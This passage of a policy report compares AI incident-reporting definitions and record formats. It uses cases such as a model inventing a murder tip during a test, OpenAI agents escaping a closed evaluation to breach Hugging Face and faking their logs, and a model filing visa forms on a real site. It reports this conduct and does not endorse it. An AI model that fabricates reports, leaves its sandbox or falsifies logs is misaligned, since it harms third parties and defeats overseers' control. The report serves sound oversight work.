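| The system was Claude Haiku 4.5 | Name and version | System name, software version |
| It sent the tip on 18 July | First known occurrence | Date of incident |
| Anthropic found it on 28 September | Free text | Date of detection |
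| Anthropic told the police on 7 October | Free text | Free text |
| It happened in Philadelphia | Field for the country only | Free text |
| It happened during a test | Free text | Free text |
| The instructions didn't rule out forms | Free text | Free text |
| The website marked the tip as spam | Free text | Free text |
| Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal tests | Actions taken | Corrective actions |
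| No known effect on the murder case | No value for "none" | No value for "none" |

The last row is awkward because the OECD makes the type of harm mandatory and offers seven types plus "other". Someone who thinks the tip did no harm has to choose "other" and explain, but someone in a hurry may choose "public interest", and the tip will then count as a case of harm to the public interest.

The dates show the largest difference between the two forms:

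```
18 July        the model sends the tip
28 September   Anthropic finds it in its logs    72 days later
 7 October     Anthropic tells the police         9 days later
 9 October     Anthropic tells the public         2 days later
```

Hoefer distinguishes at least three time intervals in this case. The police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) described this as a company "taking two months to report the incident", which sounds as if Anthropic had known all along. In fact, detection took 72 days and notification took nine. A company can shorten the first delay by reading its logs sooner and the second by reporting incidents promptly once it finds them.

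An institute that stored only one date could also draw a wrong conclusion about the model. On 9 October Anthropic said it was changing its training to reduce such behaviour. An analyst might later compare incidents from before and after that announcement. If the record carries the date of disclosure, as Incident 1629 does, a tip from July will be grouped with the later incidents and make the new training look less effective.

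The EU form handles most of this well. It has a field for the date the company realised it had to report the event, which may be later than the date it found the problem. It has no field for the date the people affected, in this case the police, were told. The detection field is labelled "date and time", but its format only has room for a date, and the time can matter too. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which also gives the date of detection, puts the tip at about 11:30 at night. If that was Philadelphia time, it was already 19 July in London.

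### Evidence for each claim

AIID's editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in most titles. This is fair to the companies, but it applies the same doubt to everything in the record. The facts about the police tip differ a lot in how well anyone has established them:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A false tip reached the website | Anthropic's logs and the police's records |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it | Anthropic's logs |
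| Nobody forwarded it to investigators | The police's statement |
| The instructions didn't rule out forms | Anthropic's report |
| The model would do this for a customer | None |

Only the first claim is supported by two sets of records kept by different organisations. A shared format could attach a source to each claim and rate the support for it on a short scale, for example "two independent records", "one party's record", "one party's statement" and "disputed".

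An institute should count the independent sources for an incident, because the number of reports is a poor substitute. Incident 1629 has 16 reports, but two are Anthropic's own publications and most of the others are press articles that retell what Anthropic disclosed, so they amount to roughly one independent source.

The EU form carries a disclaimer that submitting it is not a conclusion that its content is complete or accurate, or that the AI system caused the event. The submitter must also affirm that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The form would be more useful to a receiving institute if it let the company mark which facts it had checked.

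### What part the AI system played

The OECD has six categories for how an AI system relates to an incident, and a submitter can choose several. In three of them the system is directly involved: it was the "direct cause", it played a smaller part, or it missed something it should have caught. The other three cover people who misuse the system or rely on it too much, "human error", and systems that work as intended but break the law.

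The OECD puts misuse and overreliance in one category, though they are very different. Its examples are a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment recommendation from a diagnostic tool and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. A country couldn't use this field to find out how often criminals misuse AI. "Human error" likewise covers mistakes by developers, operators and users.

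Two people could reasonably classify the police tip differently. The model produced a false statement, which fits "direct cause". Anthropic's staff gave it incomplete instructions and didn't notice the result for ten weeks, which fits "human error" because the OECD includes inadequate monitoring in that category. They could choose both, but the record then wouldn't show which person did what.

A short chain of events would be more useful than a category:

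```json
{
  "chain": [
    { "actor": "developer", "step": "left forms out of the forbidden actions" },
    { "actor": "model",     "step": "invented a tip and submitted it" },
    { "actor": "developer", "step": "did not notice for 72 days" },
    { "actor": "website",   "step": "marked the tip as spam" }
  ]
}
```

Each step points to a different repair, and the last one explains why the damage was small. An institute could derive the OECD's categories from the chain, but it couldn't reconstruct the chain from "direct cause, human error".

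An incident report also needs to identify who wrote its account of the causes. In the EU form, the provider writes this section, and there is no separate place for a regulator or an injured party to disagree. CVE records solve this problem by giving each contributor a separate container, and incident records could do the same.

### First reports are often wrong

Companies usually have to report an incident before they understand it. The EU form deals with this better than the others. A report can be initial, follow-up, combined or final, and the company gives the expected date of its next one. The company can also use a final report to withdraw a false alarm, by concluding that the event wasn't reportable.

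It has no version number or place to mark changes. If a follow-up gives 400 affected users where the first report gave 40, the reader has to compare the two documents to notice, and can't tell whether the harm spread or someone corrected a typing error. The authority's reference number connects the reports within one country, but an institute abroad that received a copy of the first report has no way of knowing that a second exists.

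The AI Incident Database's record of the Anthropic intrusions kept changing after publication. *Problème 7672*, a French page for one report linked to all three incidents, shows 13 reports for two of them, while later pages show 16. In September the database added a fourth incident of the same kind, about an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An institute that copied the records in August would have had an incomplete account by October.

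Each update needs the incident's permanent label, a version number and a short note of what changed. Old versions should stay available, because a minister may have based a decision on one. A withdrawn report should keep its label and have the status "withdrawn". If the sender deletes it instead, other countries will keep counting their copies.

### Two reports of one event

Duplicate reports make incidents harder to count, but they often contain new information. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other animals in the United States, where reports came from one central system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. Deleting the duplicates would have lost that added information.

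The police tip could also have produced two reports, each incomplete without the other. If a police officer had noticed the tip in July, the police report might have described a false statement from an unknown sender, while Anthropic's report would have named the model.

AIID's separation of reports from incidents is the right answer to this. Each report stays as its author wrote it, and an incident record says which reports belong together. For the tip, such a record might look like this, with real dates and invented labels:

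```json
{
  "incident": "country-a/incident-31",
  "version": 3,
  "changed": "added the date on which the police were told",
  "dates": {
    "event": "2026-07-18",
    "detected": "2026-09-28",
    "affected_party_told": "2026-10-07",
    "made_public": "2026-10-09"
  },
  "reports": ["developer-a/report-5", "police-a/report-2"],
  "same_event_as": ["country-b/incident-12"],
  "during_evaluation": "developer-a/run-77"
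}
```

Somebody still has to find the duplicates. Suppose two countries hold 5,000 reports each from the same year. That makes 25 million pairs. If a program keeps only pairs whose events lie within three days of each other, about 480,000 remain:

25,000,000 × 7 / 365 ≈ 480,000

If one pair in 20 also involves the same developer, about 24,000 pairs remain, which software could rank and staff could check in part. This works only if both countries record the event date and the developer's name, which are optional in the OECD's framework. It also fails if one country records the date of the event and the other records the date it was disclosed. In the tip's case, those dates are 83 days apart, so a three-day window would not match the two reports.

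The link between duplicates should be reversible and show who made it. AIID groups some similar cases as "variants" of the first one reported when they share the same causes, harms and AI system, which keeps the list short. A variant is a separate event rather than another account of the same one, so a format should have different fields for variants and duplicates. With a single field for both, 50 people harmed in the same way would be counted as one case. The record should also give the number of occurrences, because a single incident can contain many. One of the models in Anthropic's July disclosure published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and AIID counts this as one incident.

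### Links to evaluations

The police tip and all three intrusions happened during tests, yet neither the OECD's framework nor the EU's high-risk form has a field for a test run. The OECD framework's nearest equivalent is an optional text field for steps to reproduce the incident.

Incident 1627 names Claude Opus 4.7 but leaves out facts that change what the incident means. In the July intrusions, Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring that it normally uses to prevent misuse, though they still had their safety training. A ministry that uses Opus 4.7 might assume from the report that its own assistant could do the same. It would need the evaluation record to see that the test lacked some of the protections on the public version. The ministry might still worry, because the record would also show that safety training alone hadn't stopped the model.

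A link can also connect an incident to a later test. An institute that read about the police tip could build 200 web pages with forms, give a model the same incomplete instructions and count how often it submits something false. If the result includes the incident's label, an institute in another country that finds the incident will also find the test and can run it on the model its own government uses.

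## When countries classify the same event differently

Two countries can receive the same complete report of an event and still disagree about whether it was an incident. Each applies its own definition, and the main definitions for AI all date from 2024 or later. Wei and Heim noted that there was still no consensus on the meaning of "AI incident" as of July 2025. Since then, governments have mostly added new terms.

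### Who has to report what

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) aims to make reports comparable between countries, but leaves each country to decide which events to deal with. Its definition of an incident, which the website beSpacific reprints, covers any event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly cause such harm is a hazard, and nobody is required to report either incidents or hazards.

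The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers a similar list of harms but sets higher thresholds. For example, harm to health or property must be serious. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to report to the EU's AI Office. According to the law firm act legal, the deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A near miss doesn't need its own report, but a report on a serious incident should include data on near misses that seem connected to it.

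California's law, *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), calls its reportable events "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
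3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out the deception.

New York copied this definition word for word into its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has the same definition. These laws apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that such a threshold can't account for what an AI agent can do or where people use it.

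The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions breach its operator's limits, and a "control near-miss" as an event that came close to one. If an attacker tricked the agent with a prompt injection, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count as a control incident.

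| Definition | Harm needed? | Near misses? | Who must report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | No | Nobody |
| OECD hazard | No | Yes, if harm was plausible | Nobody |
| EU serious incident | Yes, with a partial exception for rights | Only as background | Developers of the most powerful models, providers of high-risk systems |
| California critical safety incident | In three of four categories | No, apart from some deception | Developers of very large models |
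| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
| US control incident | No | Yes, under a separate name | Nobody |

The deadlines also run from different moments. Suppose a developer has good reason to suspect an incident on 1 March 2027 and confirms it on 20 March. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the company 72 hours from when it can reasonably believe an incident has happened, so its report is due on 4 March. California gives it 15 days from "discovering" the incident. If that means confirming it, the California report is due on 4 April, a month after New York's.

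Even a single law can define the same term in two different ways. In California's law, the part on company reports counts the theft of model weights only if someone dies or is injured. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes the part on employee reports, where property damage is enough.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off some of its usual safeguards and ran the models in a closed environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

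California didn't require a report. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the event "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked it against each category. Three were out because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was limited. For the fourth, they considered each element:

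- **Deception of the developer.** This was arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide it.
- **No test designed to bring it out.** This was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
- **A materially higher catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to show, since a break-in with little damage is a long way from 50 deaths.

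The research group METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. This strengthened the case for deception, but the question of catastrophic risk remained open.

In the EU, OpenAI notified the authorities. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Anthropic is also under investigation, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The break-in happened before 2 August, the date *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives for the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers.

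Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it did, but warn that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

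OpenAI's notification therefore doesn't prove that the breach was legally a serious incident, since a company may report an event as a precaution. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report for another event, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

The breach is easier to classify under the American guidance, which came out about three months later. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but only inside the test, so their attack on Hugging Face was a control incident, an uninstructed breach of the limits OpenAI had set. For Hugging Face, the same event was a cybersecurity incident. Under the guidance, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while the target of a cybersecurity incident is a computer system or information. The OECD's definition probably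 covers the breach as harm to property.

### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's model did much less damage when it filed incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. Hoefer recounts that the department said its systems were never compromised, and that Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

Without harm, this event isn't an OECD incident, and it is unlikely to be a serious incident in the EU. It doesn't fit any of California's categories either, because there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. It could be an OECD hazard if harm was plausible. Some might argue that it was, because thousands of such applications would have delayed real travellers. Others might argue that 20 incomplete forms could never have harmed anyone.

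Hoefer thinks the event looks a lot like a control incident, because the model left its practice copy of the site for the real one. But the model's uninstructed actions must also be "significant". The American guidance doesn't define that term and leaves severity scores for future work, so a cautious reader could call the event a near-miss.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
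| OECD | Incident, probably | Hazard, or neither |
| EU serious incident | Disputed | Probably not |
| California critical safety incident | No, according to the state | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably as in California | No |
| US guidance | Control incident | Control incident, probably |

An institute that searched a foreign collection for "serious incidents" might find neither event, while a search for "control incidents" should return both.

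### What a crosswalk loses

A crosswalk between two sets of labels works well if each label has one counterpart. These definitions rarely line up that neatly. Suppose an American institute has 24 reports and converts them to the OECD's terms for a colleague abroad. The numbers are invented, and harm was plausible in every case:

| What the American institute recorded | Reports | OECD term |
|---|---|---|
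| Control incident, harm followed | 3 | Incident |
| Attacker hijacked the agent, harm followed | 4 | Incident |
| Control incident, no harm | 5 | Hazard |
| Control near-miss | 12 | Hazard |

The colleague receives 7 incidents and 17 hazards. Both figures are correct, but the colleague can't tell from them how often agents broke their limits without being told to. Agents did this in 8 of the 24 cases, though the converted labels alone are consistent with any number from 0 to 24.

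Converting the labels back adds errors. If software gives each report the most common original label for its category, all 7 incidents become hijacked agents and all 17 hazards become near-misses. Two thirds of the reports get the right label, but no control incidents remain. No improvement to the crosswalk can prevent this, because the first conversion removed the information needed to tell the original labels apart.

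The same term can also have different definitions. Wei and Heim call an event a near miss if it could have led to harm but didn't. By their definition, the visa applications were probably a near miss. Under the American guidance, they were probably an incident, because that guidance defines a near-miss as an event in which the agent almost broke its limits. A crosswalk that treated the two terms as equivalent because they look alike would therefore be wrong.

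### Facts first, labels second

A record should therefore begin with what people observed, and then list the label that each country gave it. For the Hugging Face breach, part of it might look like this, with an invented record number and an invented "country-a" institute:

```json
{
  "incident": "country-a/incident-40",
  "observed": {
    "action": "agents entered another company's systems",
    "operator_told_them_to": false,
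    "attacker_told_them_to": false,
    "limit_crossed": "no internet access",
    "during": "internal evaluation",
    "known_deaths_or_injuries": 0
  },
  "labels": [
    { "rule": "US guidance, version 1.0",
      "label": "control incident",
      "assigned_by": "country-a" },
    { "rule": "California SB 53",
      "label": "below threshold",
      "assigned_by": "California Office of Emergency Services",
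      "date": "2026-08-10" },
    { "rule": "EU AI Act",
      "label": "undecided",
      "assigned_by": "country-a" }
  ]
}
```

An institute in a country with a different rule can apply its own rule to the observed facts without asking California or Brussels to change anything. The first two true-or-false fields also separate the cases that the OECD's terms combined.

Labels need a date and a version because laws change. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, used a wider term, "safety incident". This included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", in the words of the National Law Review. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the example of a model that acted on its own "other than at the request of a user". The Hugging Face breach might well have qualified. The governor signed the narrower version on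 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Congress could change the rules again. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about a federal bill called FRONTIER, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override. If that happened, a file that recorded only "critical safety incident: no" would refer to a rule that no longer applied. If the file also recorded the facts of the event, an institute could reclassify the event under the new rule.

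California's law requires the state to collect only four items, and none of them is the model's name. Most of the facts would have to come from a longer form or from follow-up questions.

### When the facts are judgements too

Someone could object that this only moves the disagreement. "The AI caused the harm" looks like a fact, but people have to decide it, often with little evidence. Written as rules, the definitions contain many such decisions:

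```
OECD incident        = AI contributed AND harm followed
California, kind 3   = developer lost control AND death or injury
US control incident  = not instructed AND limit crossed AND significant
```

Applying the terms "contributed", "lost control" and "significant" requires judgement. Gomez and colleagues faced this problem with reports of psychological harm among chatbot users. To test causation, they asked whether the harm would have happened without the AI, but they found this impossible to answer for a single conversation.

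In another case, OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later attacked a school. Gomez and colleagues excluded the case because AI wasn't part of the chain of causes. The OECD's reporting framework has a category for human error, so another institute could have included it.

Sources can disagree on even simple facts. Arnold and Llerena write that agents built on two models attacked Hugging Face, while KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report of three models.

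The objection is right about causation, and a format shouldn't have a "cause" field that accepts only yes or no. But some statements need much less interpretation than others. Two engineers can check the statement "The log entries don't match the agent's actions", while "The agent deceived OpenAI" also requires a view on what deception means for a machine. The record can hold both, as long as the second has a named author and a level of confidence. Arnold and Llerena wrote before METR's findings on the faked logs came out. A record with a field for mismatches between logs and actions could have been updated with those findings without anyone settling what deception means.

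Any shared format also requires institutes to choose which facts to collect. An investigator working only under California's law has little reason to record whether an attacker had hijacked the agent. The shared list should therefore cover every element of every member's definition and allow "unknown" as an answer.

### Measuring whether people agree

Institutes can find out by experiment which fields work as facts. They give the same event descriptions to two people, who classify them separately, and then compare the answers. The raw share of matching answers is too generous, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

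kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Say that two institutes classify 100 events and agree on 70. If each calls half of the events incidents, chance alone would give 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% agreement. Kappa is then

(0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

So they achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

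The correction matters most for rare labels, and serious incidents are rare. Here is another invented set of 100 events:

| | B: serious | B: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| **A: serious** | 2 | 4 |
| **A: not serious** | 4 | 90 |

The institutes agree on 92% of events. Each labels 94% of events "not serious", so they would agree on about 88.7% by chance (0.06² + 0.94²), and kappa is only about 0.29. They agree on two of the ten events that at least one institute considers serious. Because kappa depends so much on how common each label is, institutes should publish the table of classifications as well.

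A kappa from a small sample is also very uncertain. Its standard error is roughly

√(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

For the first example, with n = 100, this is about 0.09, and the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.58. With only ten events, the interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.97, which is too wide to be of much use.

Related classifications give reason for caution about expecting countries to agree. The security professionals surveyed by Wunder and colleagues barely agreed on the scope of software flaws, and the OECD's monitor lists different harms in its two entries for the same Anthropic intrusions. Gomez and colleagues don't report a kappa, a measure of agreement between assessors, for their own classifications, and they acknowledge that different assessors might decide some cases differently.

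A joint exercise in classifying 100 or 200 past events would take few resources compared with the Network's tests of models. If kappa, a measure of agreement, was low for a field, the institutes could rewrite the field's definition and repeat the exercise, or treat each classification as an opinion and record who gave it.

### Which events other countries should hear about

An institute can't send every report to every other country. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, assessed against the regulations in force in April 2026, for deciding which events need an international response:

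1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
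6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The result is "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information) or "discard". When Gomez and colleagues tried this on ten events, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

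The fourth criterion is the most useful for a shared format, because one country may see only part of a pattern. In one of the ten cases, users of the image generator Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people per hour at the peak. A single image might rank at level 2 or 3, too low to escalate. Institutes can group such cases across borders only if they record causes comparably.

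The severity scale is less reliable. Gomez and colleagues rate the combined harm from these images at level 4 or 5 in one passage, but report in another that the harm didn't reach level 4 in any single category. Escalation on grounds of severity starts at level 4, so another institute following the written scale could have reached a different result.

The Hugging Face breach wasn't among the ten test cases, but it would probably meet the third criterion, loss of control. The visa applications are closer to a test case that was classified as an alert, in which a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work.

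Some harms show up as a rate across many users rather than as distinct events. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If every week like this triggered an alarm, people would soon ignore the alarms. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the rate and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. For this, institutes would need a regular series of figures instead of incident reports, and developers would first have to agree on what to count.

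### The case for near misses

Under most current laws, an institute learns about a failure only after it has harmed someone. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making near misses reportable and applying the rules to training, evaluation and developers' internal use of models. The public learned of the recent break-ins only because companies, independent researchers or government testers chose to disclose them. The limited investigations that followed still produced concrete lessons about safer systems.

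Arnold and Llerena also argue that, under California's fourth category, a company has to work out whether its model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it knows whether to report. Governments need reports to find this out. Arnold and Llerena would prefer a wider trigger, such as unexpected behaviour that points to advanced hacking ability, as long as the first report is short.

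There would be far more near misses than incidents, and they would be harder to count. If a safeguard blocks the same agent 1,000 times in an afternoon, one company could file a single near miss and another could file 1,000. A shared rule could adapt the way software vulnerabilities are counted, grouping attempts that a single fix would stop and recording the number of attempts in a separate field. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could submit less urgent material periodically and in aggregate.

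Companies may also hesitate to describe their own failures so frankly, since a report can become evidence against them. A report to one government doesn't automatically reach the country concerned. Fischer and Presta report that after an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government, then e-mailed a general public inbox.

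## Sharing records that contain secret, personal or dangerous material

An institute can have a complete record of a finding and still be unable to send all of it abroad. Most of the trouble comes from these kinds of material:

- Personal data. Logs of real conversations contain names, illnesses and family quarrels. An institute that forwarded ChatGPT's false story about the Norwegian father would be repeating an accusation of murder against a real man.
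- Trade secrets, such as system prompts and the design of safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British testers "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to the AI Security Institute.
- Details that would help an attacker. If a certain text breaks a model's safeguards, the text is the best evidence for the finding, but anyone who gets hold of it can use it.
- Classified findings. If the testers used secret knowledge about weapons, even the score may be secret, because it shows how much of that knowledge the model has.
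- Unpublished test questions, which lose their value once models train on them.

### Protecting test questions

Suppose a test has 200 questions and 40 of them leak onto the web. A new model can solve half of the questions by itself, but it has seen the leaked ones in training and gets them all right. Its score will be

(160 × 0.5 + 40) / 200 = 60%

An institute that didn't know about the leak would report ten points of progress that hadn't happened. On a safety test, the model might instead have learned to refuse those 40 dangerous requests only when they were worded exactly as in the test, and would look safer than it is.

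Institutes can keep their questions private and exchange only scores, but then other institutes can't spot a bad question, such as the hacking puzzle in the third joint exercise that named the wrong file. A reasonable compromise is to send a random sample of the questions and stop using those afterwards. Some testers also put a "canary", a unique random string, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. This relies on the developers' cooperation, and it fails if somebody copies a question without the string.

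Testing a closed model through its developer's servers shows the questions to the developer, so a record should list who has seen them. Question hashes, such as those in *Every Eval Ever*, can also reveal questions, because an outsider who guesses a question can hash it and look for a match. Institutes can prevent this by mixing a secret key into every hash.

### What the law allows

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, investigations, national security and classified information. They may send confidential information outside the EU where necessary, in line with international and trade agreements. The recipient must be a "regulatory authority" in a country whose confidentiality arrangement with the EU or the member state guarantees adequate protection.

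The word "regulatory" could exclude some institutes. Britain's institute tests models but doesn't regulate their developers, and the American centre works through voluntary agreements, so a cautious lawyer in Brussels might conclude that neither qualifies. A similar clause in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, uses the term "relevant authorities", which would cover an institute much more easily.

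The two laws also differ on when an authority may disclose confidential information it received from another authority. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the supplying authority's agreement. Article 78 requires only consultation, and only when the information concerns certain high-risk systems used by police, border or asylum authorities and disclosure would endanger public and national security. A record should name its originator and state whether a recipient must ask before forwarding it.

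Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk or exercise their powers, so an EU authority may not be able to demand every fact that another country's definition of an incident needs. Authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the original purpose, so a shared archive would need a deletion date on each restricted part and a way to tell other countries when that date changes.

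Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), which gives the text of the Act with the July amendments, shows that EU data protection law also applies. Removing names from a chat log often isn't enough, because a job, a town and a rare illness can together identify someone.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for a structural imbalance and proposes confidential but enforceable access for regulators. The post weakens its criticism by quoting a clause about not hindering "effective enforcement" that isn't in the Article. The actual text lists the Act's effective implementation among the things that confidentiality must protect. However, the Article leaves each authority to decide what to do when protecting a trade secret conflicts with warning another country.

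### What developers agree to

For most models, a developer's permission matters as much as the law. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) commits the British and American institutes to share information in accordance with national laws "and contracts". If a contract with a developer forbids sharing, the agreement between the governments doesn't override it.

The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in 2024 and gave its results to the American institute under this arrangement, as Alder reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

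The published terms of newer agreements include little about foreign recipients. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release and in classified environments. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from across the US government can take part in the testing. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement mentions information-sharing but doesn't specify whether results may be shared with another country, such as Japan.

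Britain's arrangements are similarly open-ended. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the British institute "priority technical access" for 36 months. It is not legally binding, and the parties cannot process personal data between them without a separate agreement. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* says only that the partners may develop a programme for sharing technical information. Binding contracts may exist alongside both memoranda. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes plans to share information with Britain, again without any confidentiality terms.

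Before a test begins, institutes should settle which fields they may send abroad. If a developer can decide this after seeing the score, it will approve good results for sharing more readily than bad ones, and institutes abroad will get too favourable a picture.

### A public core with restricted annexes

The usual answer to all this is to split a record. A public core holds what everyone may read, and separate annexes hold the rest. Take the invented flaw 88 again, a text that can break model X's safeguards:

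```json
{
  "flaw": "flaw-88",
  "marking": "TLP:CLEAR",
  "model": "developer-a/model-x/3",
  "safeguards": "public-7",
  "attempts": 500,
  "failures": 60,
  "attack_text": { "value": null, "reason": "masked" },
  "annexes": [{
    "contains": "attack text, 500 transcripts",
    "marking": "TLP:RED",
    "sha256": "e41c...",
    "request_from": "country-a"
  }]
}
```

Everyone can see that an attack exists, which model it affects and how often it works, but only selected people can see its text. A country that considers even those details too sensitive to share could answer hit/no-hit queries, as police forces do with DNA, revealing only whether it has a matching record.

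Facts that change the meaning of a result have to stay in the core. If an institute moved the "safeguards" field to the annex because the developer considered it confidential, readers couldn't tell whether the attack works on the public product or only on a special version for testers.

**Handling marks.** "TLP" is the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to say how far a recipient may spread something. FIRST (2022), the association of such teams that maintains it, recognises four labels:

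| Label | Who may see the material |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a stricter form of amber, does not allow sharing with the recipient's clients. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on AI incidents is marked TLP:CLEAR on every page.

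Institutes would need to define "clients" and "community". A security company knows who its clients are, but an AI institute's clients could be one ministry or the entire government. If nobody specifies the community for the green label, it defaults to people who work in cyber defence, which would include many private companies and leave out most AI testers. TLP is also for sensitive but unclassified material, according to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Classified annexes have to travel through governments' own secure channels.

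**STIX.** Security teams exchange records of attacks in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a JSON format that describes things such as attackers and suspicious web addresses as separate objects and records the relationships between them. A sender can mark a whole object or single fields to restrict sharing. *Granular Markings*, a chapter of the STIX specification, gives the example of an object whose name is marked green, its description amber and its detection pattern red.

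Links between records need markings too. In a worked example, OASIS's *Using Granular Markings* connects two objects and labels the relationship TLP:RED because one of the objects is TLP:RED. Similarly, a link between an AI incident and an evaluation may reveal which secret model a company was testing, even if each record is harmless to publish on its own. OASIS's *Using Marking Definitions* adds that nobody can edit a marking definition after it is created. To change the terms, the sender creates a new definition and points the object to it.

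TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) moves these objects between computers:

1. Country A's institute sets up a server with several collections, for example one for public cores and one for annexes.
2. Country B's software logs in over an encrypted connection and gets a list of the collections it may read.
3. It asks for everything added since its last visit.
4. The server sends the objects with their marks, and Country B's software files them accordingly.

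STIX has no standard object for an AI evaluation, but users can define new ones. Institutes could also use the marks and the transport with their own record format. Neither system can stop a recipient from forwarding a file marked red. If a field is too dangerous to share with a recipient, the sender has to remove it before sending the record.

**A hash of the annex.** The "sha256" line in the example lets a recipient check the annex later:

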